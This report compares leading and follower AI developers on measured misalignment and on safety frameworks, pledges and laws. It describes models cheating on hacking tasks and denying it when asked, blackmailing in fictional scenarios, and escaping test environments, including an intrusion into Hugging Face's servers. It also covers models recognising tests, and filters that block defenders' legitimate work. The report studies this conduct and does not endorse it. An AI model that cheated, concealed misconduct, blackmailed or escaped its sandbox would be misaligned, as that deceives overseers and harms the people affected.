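The UK's AI Security Institute also looked for cheating, but only in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The security news site CyberScoop lists the five models as GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated on hacking tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. These results show that the leaders have not solved the problem, and that a follower can't check its own model just by asking it. They don't show whether followers' models cheat more, because the institute tested none.

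An older result even favours the followers. CAISI searched its records of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, for models that had found the answers online. It reported three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's QwQ. Four cases are too few to rank companies, but they show that cheating takes some skill, so a weaker follower may look honest because it could not find a way to cheat.

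There is more direct evidence for GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. This broke no rule, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers.

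Cheating can also distort measurements of the capability lag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks each and checked every run, by hand or by audit, for illegitimate solutions. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. If followers cheat more than leaders, a benchmark that counts only correct answers will make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

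Kouremetis also tested whether an instruction could stop the cheating. A few lines of text that listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop about as large as many of the differences between developers. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

An agent's teammates can affect its behaviour even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If this holds for teams that mix models from several developers, a follower's badly aligned agent could make a leader's agent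 behave worse. A rate such as Gray Swan's applies to a model in a particular setting, and the same model may do far better or worse in another.

### Blackmail and honesty in Kimi K3

Cheating on a task is a milder form of misalignment than blackmail. The blackmail scenario in Agarwal's audit comes from a test Anthropic designed, in which a fictional company threatens the model's goals or its continued operation. The audit tested Kimi K3 both through Moonshot's filtered service with reasoning on and on the unfiltered weights with reasoning off.

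| Model | Runs with blackmail | Honesty score (1 is best) | Runs in which the model stated that it was in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service | 4% | 0.94 | 73% to 93%, depending on the judge |
| Kimi K3, published weights | 22% to 26% | 0.51 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.85 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.54 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 0.43 | 1% |

The honesty score comes from MASK, a test of whether a model stays truthful when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead.

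One person did the audit, and each scenario is a single message with no tools, so the scenarios are further from real agent work than Gray Swan's. Kimi K3 also looked much worse in the second set-up, where its willingness to argue for undermining human control was 95%, up from 7% in the first, so a single figure for its alignment would mislead.

The comparison between followers is more reliable. Even the higher of Kimi K3's two blackmail rates is about a quarter of DeepSeek's. In both set-ups, Kimi K3 also refused to leak secrets or let someone die in the scenarios where Agarwal tested this. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, blackmailed more often than Kimi K3 did on Moonshot's service. So two Chinese developers of open models, both a few months behind the leaders, scored at nearly opposite ends of the scale.

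Followers' models have also seriously misbehaved outside such fictional stories. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a US security firm found that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken out of theirs.

### Models that recognise the test

The last column of the table points to a problem with every comparison of this kind, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Kimi K3's reasoning included the name of the test in 42 of 100 runs and mentioned Anthropic in 53.

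In June 2026, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, used its own version of Anthropic's test to compare how often different developers' models recognise that they are being tested. The leader's model, Claude Opus 4.5, did so most often, at nearly 80%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 at 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning.

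These differences could reverse a ranking. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of all test runs and recognises the test in a share *r*, and that it always behaves well when it recognises the test. All of its misconduct then falls in the remaining runs, where the rate is

u = m / (1 − r)

If Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had each resorted to blackmail in 4% of runs, Neo Research's recognition rates would imply a hidden rate of 4 / 0.20 = 20% for Claude and 4 / 0.83 = 4.8% for DeepSeek. The two models would have the same score but differ about fourfold in the situations that matter. As *r* approaches 1, the test stops being informative. Agarwal read the 100 Kimi K3 runs by hand and found that every one contained a statement that the situation was a test, so the low 4% rate gives almost no information about what the model would do if it believed the threat was real.

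Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, although the formula assumes it does. When Agarwal ran Kimi K3 from its published weights, it recognised the blackmail test in 91% of runs and blackmailed someone in at least 22%, so it did both in at least 13%. A model may reason that blackmail in a story harms nobody. When leaders' models attacked real systems during the UK institute's tests, its researchers were unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Recognition can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and testers seldom know which.

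This objection does not easily explain some results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blackmailed nobody in 100 runs, including about 39 in which it gave no sign of recognising the test, while DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never mentioned a test and blackmailed nearly every time. To explain so large a difference, Claude would have to have often recognised the test without saying so. That is possible, because both Agarwal and Neo Research could count only what the models wrote down. They also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned being tested at different rates, 1% and 17%, on versions of the same test.

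Anthropic also cautions, in its own research on model conduct, that a low failure rate may mean only that the testers did not find the version of the scenario in which that model fails. Companies have studied their own models' weaknesses longest, so outside tests built on a leader's scenarios may miss the ways a follower's model goes wrong.

### Why some models cheat more

Model size might explain part of the spread among Google's models, since Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models. Size is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's spread, because Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 belong to the same line and still differ by ten points.

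Some of the most capable models in Gray Swan's test cheated least, although greater capability ought to make cheating worse. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Either OpenAI and Anthropic did something that outweighed their models' extra ability, or their models have become better at cheating in ways that Gray Swan's graders miss. The test can't rule out the second, more worrying explanation.

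Neo Research's co-founder, Clement Neo, favours effort on alignment as the explanation. Neo told the South China Morning Post that Western laboratories such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment research while Chinese ones had concentrated on capability benchmarks. The fall from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 fits the idea that sustained work helps. But Grok 4.7 is a Western model, and Kimi K3 did much better than DeepSeek, so effort seems to vary more by company than by country.

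The design of the training tasks probably matters as much. A follower that catches up through months of intensive reinforcement learning must write or buy many tasks with automatic checks, and the model learns to cheat when those checks are faulty. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability in two months of such training. Irregular warns that rewarding correct answers regardless of method could reinforce the violations it saw in that model. Leaders under pressure to release quickly run the same risk, which may be why their models cheat too.

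Researchers disagree about how much harm such habits do beyond the tasks themselves. Faisal reports that Anthropic's research in August found models that learned to cheat in training and then developed more serious misalignment. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a LessWrong post, describes a case in which cheating did not lead to broader misalignment. A commenter there suggests that safety training during reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, may prevent cheating from leading to broader misalignment. A developer could test this conjecture by training two copies of a model on the same faulty tasks, one with the safety training and one without.

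## Safety frameworks: who signed, who published and who followed through

A developer's frontier safety framework is the best public evidence of what the developer will do if its next model proves dangerous. Outsiders cannot test this the way they can test a model's behavior.

A company adopts a safety framework in four steps. It signs a pledge to write one, publishes the document, makes the commitments in it specific enough for others to check, and then carries them out. Companies that followed the first adopters have dropped out at each step.

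### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (Z.ai) among them. Four more joined later: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Officials last added names in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

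A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, reproduces the text of the commitments. Every signatory promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. It also had to give examples of situations that would cross them, describe how it would reduce the risks, and say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If nothing could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

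Signatories could change their approach later but promised to explain the changes in public. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for missing the deadline. The forum post warned that people might not notice if a company published "a basically meaningless" policy. It also expressed regret that signatories had promised nothing about models they use only internally.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

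By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Six had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on a user's device.

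The count did not grow over the next nine months. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and, in September 2026, still found only twelve developers that had published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework from Z.ai or Mistral.

Half a year earlier, in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute had instead listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented, relying partly on companies' own answers. METR found no Z.ai framework at about the same time, so Z.ai may have counted a document that others would not call a framework. These counts would also miss any framework that a company gave to the European Union's AI Office without publishing it.

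Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories published one, but neither did Mistral in France or Inflection in the United States.

Several important followers never signed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names Alibaba and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and METR's list does not include Moonshot or the American company Reflection. None of the four is among Zhu's twelve developers.

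Every company with a framework had signed the pledge, but that doesn't show that signing made them publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had policies by the time of the Seoul summit, and a company willing to write a framework is also more likely to promise one. But Meta and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the pledge's deadline, and xAI published a draft that month, so the deadline probably led at least some of them to publish sooner.

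#### How late the followers were

METR dates the first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. The lags below run from that month.

| Company | First published framework | Lag behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 months |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 months |
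| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 or 23 months |
| Nvidia | By December 2025 | At most 27 months |
| Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral | None by September 2026 | At least 36 months |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (never signed) | None by September 2026 | At least 36 months |

The figures for the last six companies are minimum lags. They are already about five times as long as the capability lag in hacking, which AISI estimated in July 2026 to be seven months at most.

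That comparison is a little harsh on the followers, because Anthropic published its policy well before its models could do severe harm, so a follower could safely wait a while. But in 2025 several leading companies could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon. If followers trail the leaders in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, the strongest of them reached the same point by mid-2026. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot had no published rules for what to do at that point.

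### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. To find out how often this happens, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them.

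On each criterion, a score of 0% meant the company's framework did not mention the subject, 50% meant it gave decent information with important gaps, and 100% meant its commitments were exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One criterion was whether the company had stated the most risk it would accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate.

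| Company | Overall | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

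The three leaders average 29% and the other nine companies 16%, but most of the difference comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google came fifth, behind Meta and the Emirati company G42, largely because it reserved so much discretion for itself. G42's third place deserves some suspicion, since SaferAI helped write its framework.

Meta earned the highest mark, 41%, for describing how a model could lead to a catastrophe. In one of its scenarios, an AI system breaks into a fully updated corporate network and completes the whole attack without human help. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic but scored higher on this measure, so a later framework can be better than an earlier one in some respects.

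A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. All of those provisions are public, so a company writing its first framework could borrow them with far less effort than it takes to build a monitoring team or filter training data. Difficulty is therefore an unconvincing excuse for having no framework.

These scores are a rough measure of what companies have promised. A company gets credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's first place may be out of date, because its score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

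#### Changes to the text

Zhu found that seven of the twelve companies have issued at least two labelled versions of their frameworks. The other five, including Amazon and Nvidia, have issued only one, although their models have become far more capable since.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared the changes with each company's account of them. The companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

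The contrast between Anthropic and xAI doesn't depend on that coding. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2, so readers can see exactly what changed. xAI has revised its framework four times and explained none of the revisions, although it promised at Seoul to explain such changes publicly.

### Whether companies keep their promises

xAI provides the clearest example of a broken commitment. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their test results, although it had committed in its framework to share those results. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

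Late that year, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had substantially implemented its framework. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI had no procedure linking a breach to a release decision.

Z.ai, by contrast, held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks even though no published framework required it to. A company's published framework, or the lack of one, is therefore an unreliable guide to how the company will act.

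In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically whether sixteen companies had kept eight older commitments, made to the Biden administration in 2023 or 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and answered them from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

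OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average company 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Meta and Amazon as well as the leaders, took the top six places. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, which suggests that persuading a reluctant company to sign late achieves less than the list of signatories implies. But large companies publish more about themselves, and Wang and colleagues could credit only what a company had made public.

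### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their safety frameworks and other practices. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

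| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
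| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies and the rest, but suggested that recent steps by some lower-ranked companies might help close it. Seven months later, only Meta had improved, rising from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller framework and did more testing. Alibaba kept its grade. Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, with xAI dropping from fourth place to seventh. The grade of OpenAI, one of the top three, also fell, so the gap did not widen as much as the lower-ranked companies' decline would suggest.

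The three failing grades went to an American, a Chinese and a French company. The French company, Mistral, came last even though it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most of the world. The reviewers complained that Mistral's leaders play down severe risks and that its models do badly on safety tests.

#### How far to trust the grades

The reviewers worked mostly from public documents, so a company that does good work without publishing it will get a poor grade. Answering the institute's questionnaire was one of the 37 indicators, and the five of the nine companies that answered took the top five places. xAI had answered for every earlier edition but not this one, which may explain part of its fall. It can't explain all of it, because the reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children on a large scale.

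The reviewers could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A difference of a hundredth of a point, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, therefore means nothing. The framework grades also do not independently support SaferAI's study, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

The gap between leaders and followers is more robust. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than all six followers in all six areas, so no weighting of the areas would put a follower ahead of a leader. The size of the gap varies by area. In current harms, where the reviewers could use benchmark results and the record of real incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba were only a third of a grade behind OpenAI and Google. In risk assessment, where the reviewers had to rely on what companies disclose about their own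 testing, Z.ai and Alibaba got an F while the three leaders got a C+.

Part of the followers' apparent lag is thus a lag in disclosure. That is still a shortcoming, because governments and customers cannot rely on a test that nobody outside the company has seen. But a lag in disclosure is weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are than the jailbreak results for DeepSeek and Moonshot.

### The Chinese companies' own pledge

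Counting only the Seoul signatories makes Chinese companies look less engaged than they are. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks, and fix the problems they found.

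In July 2025 the organisers issued a revised version, which added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Five new companies signed. DeepSeek was absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to hack and to copy themselves, but has not published the results.

Western analysts disagree about what the pledge means. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), compared it with the Seoul commitments and saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on the need for safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this reading is wrong because the two groups use the same word for different aims.

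Colville points to standards that the Chinese authorities issued a few months after the pledge, with input from ten of its seventeen signatories. A developer must test its model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and update the questions monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's work. Passing a test for this kind of "safety" does not make a model less useful to someone building a weapon.

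Colville is right about the tests that Chinese developers must pass, but official concern has since broadened. In September 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which includes preventing loss of control among its principles. In the preface, the committee warns that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee or control. The framework doesn't bind companies, but it makes it harder to argue that "safety" in Chinese policy means only censorship.

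Even on Singer's reading, the Chinese companies promised less than the Seoul signatories did. The terms that Zhang and colleagues quote cover testing and repair, but include no threshold of danger and no promise to withhold a model. Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese regulators should require frameworks with such thresholds.

Chinese companies could take those thresholds from a domestic framework instead of an American rival's. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published one as an example for developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protections, and "red lines", beyond which it may have to stop development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, and the framework specifies tests for it. The laboratory published the framework 22 months after Anthropic's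 first policy and before any Chinese company published its own.

Chinese developers rarely publish the results of their safety tests, so outsiders can't see how far the companies look for the dangers that worry Western developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and the companies had published results by launch day for only nine.

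The percentage may make the companies' record look worse than it is. Many of the 857 models predate the pledge, and the signatories promised to test their models, which they may have done privately. SemiAnalysis's figures also cover only Chinese companies, so they don't show how much better Western followers do. But a company that has tested a model before launch could publish a summary with little extra work, and these nine almost never published one.

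The companies show some signs of change. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had created a safety department and that Moonshot had taken steps to curb the use of Kimi for offensive hacking.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Companies made two new pledges in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

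Outside auditors with access to a company could check whether it follows what it has published, a check the earlier pledges lacked. The institute's reviewers found in July that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. An auditor with real access would be a large change for xAI, though how large depends on standards that nobody has yet published and on whether the auditors may report what they find. The accord is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments.

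Amazon and Reflection are not among the six, although both released strong downloadable models this autumn. Nor is Mistral or any Chinese company.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Many of the same companies had promised more in Seoul two and a half years earlier, when each signatory accepted a deadline and agreed to set its own limits.

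The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks already scored highest, joined both of the autumn's pledges.

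## Why companies adopt or drop safeguards: cost, law and rivals

Z.ai, Mistral and Moonshot could have borrowed most of a safety framework from their rivals, but none had published one by September 2026. A company that goes without a practice this easy to copy probably doesn't want it enough.

In a simple economic model, followers want safeguards less than leaders do. Safeguards cost money and irritate some users, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the people an attacker would have harmed. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer *c*, earns it *b* in extra sales and avoided lawsuits, and spares outsiders harm worth *h*. The company gains from adopting it only if *b* > *c*, but society gains whenever *b* + *h* > *c*. A follower may have a smaller *b* and a larger *c* than a leader. It can't offer the best model, so it has to win customers by being cheaper or less restrictive,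 and safeguards make both harder.

### The price of a filter

Anthropic has measured how much computing its Constitutional Classifiers use and how many ordinary requests they block. These are separate models that screen requests and answers, mainly for help with chemical and biological weapons. In early 2025 its researchers reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing use and blocked a further 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, a new version added about 1% to computing use and blocked 0.05% of ordinary requests. It saved computing by running a simple check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one.

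Costs of this size can't explain why a follower with a cheap model would go without a filter. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost AISI $6.12 per hacking task, well under half the price of Claude Opus 4.6. If Z.ai had added Anthropic's older, costlier filter and passed on the full cost, the price would have risen by 23.7% to $7.57, still half of what Opus cost.

Staff are probably a larger expense. A team that investigates misuse costs about the same whether it protects a million customers or a hundred million, so a small company pays more per customer. The rate of wrongly blocked requests can also be low on average but high for particular users. For example, security engineers legitimately handle attack code every day, whereas few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents for innocent reasons.

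### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face found that an AI system had broken into its servers. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, used two flaws in the dataset-processing software to run its own code, and collected passwords and other credentials. It spread to several groups of machines over a weekend.

To analyze the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's staff first tried leading AI models through their developers' commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face doesn't name the models it tried first, but *OpenAI Models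 Hack Hugging Face*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the intruders were two models that OpenAI, a leading AI company, was testing: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They had escaped their test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test.

This is the best-known example of a customer choosing a follower's model because it was less restrictive, but Hugging Face also stayed with the model because running it in-house kept the stolen credentials on its own machines. Z.ai earned no fee from the download, though it gained a lot of publicity. Many smaller victims could not easily do the same, because GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026) and needs expensive hardware.

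Hugging Face distributes open models, so it benefits when they have a good reputation. But it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It also advised other companies to have a suitable model of their own ready before an attack.

Other defenders have had similar trouble. SC Media quotes Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, who remains an Anthropic customer but still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because the filters on newer models increasingly block legitimate work. Two anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the burden falls heavily on security professionals.

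Verified access can reduce this drawback. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already allows exemptions for trusted users from its filters for chemical and biological weapons. A similar exemption for hacking could have let Hugging Face's staff work without opening the model to everyone, if they had enrolled before the attack.

### Whether customers and investors reward safety

Business customers would be expected to pay for protections that benefit them. GLM-5.2's good resistance to hijacking fits this expectation, but cheating fits it less well. A coding agent that fakes its results also harms the paying customer, yet the open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated more than the best closed ones. Customers may not notice the cheating, or the developers of open-weight models may want to stop it but not know how.

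At least one developer has lost business with a very large customer because it limited how its model could be used. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A developer with looser limits could bid for that work.

Mistral presents the absence of built-in restrictions as a service to customers. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company said, in response to its failing grade in the AI Safety Index, that open weights let businesses build the controls that suit them. It also warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". A bank may well know better than Mistral what its chatbot should refuse, but customers will choose controls that protect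 themselves, and a person planning an attack will not add any.

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to others. The institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. The companies being sued include OpenAI and Google. Such claims give developers a reason to protect vulnerable users, whose conversations can serve as evidence. Developers have less reason to fear a lawsuit over an attack by someone using a downloaded model, because the victims might never learn which model the attacker used.

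Insurers could encourage safeguards by charging less to cover safer models. But in late 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An exclusion might make customers choose models more carefully, since they would bear the losses themselves, but it applies equally to well-protected and badly protected models.

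Listing on a stock exchange has not been enough to make companies publish a safety framework either. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and neither had published one eight months later. Investors may still have influenced Z.ai's decision in August to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, since a listed company has more to lose from a scandal.

### What the law requires of followers

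If the market does little to reward safety, governments can require it. Europe, California and China all have rules that apply to some of the companies following the leaders, as well as to the leaders themselves.

| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers offering a model in the EU, normally if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Most models that a company uses only internally |
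| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report test results and serious incidents | Any minimum standard of safety |
| China's rules for generative AI | Companies offering such services to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities | Internal research and services offered only abroad |

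#### Size thresholds

The European and Californian thresholds count the arithmetic operations used in training, which are a rough guide to capability. An efficient follower can match an older leader's model while staying below them. The usual estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its model of December 2024, so its main training run took about

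6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That amount of computing is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Newer models are larger. The European Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough, but California's test has no such exception. A start-up could therefore publish a dangerous model without California law requiring it to have a safety framework, because it used too little computing or earned too little money.

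#### Europe's code of practice

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers was due to start a year later. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show its compliance another way.

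Signing the code has been a poor guide to a company's safety performance. xAI accepted the safety chapter and got a failing grade in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, while Meta rejected the code and improved its grade. Mistral is harder to judge because it may have a safety framework that it has not published. The code requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks.

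#### California's disclosure law

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a large developer's published promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

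The law also requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Unannounced revisions like those Zhu found are therefore a legal risk for large developers.

#### Whether the deadlines worked

Some documents clearly exist because of these laws. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. OpenAI says that this framework, unlike its older Preparedness Framework, depends on the legal thresholds for computing. Anthropic has also written a separate compliance framework.

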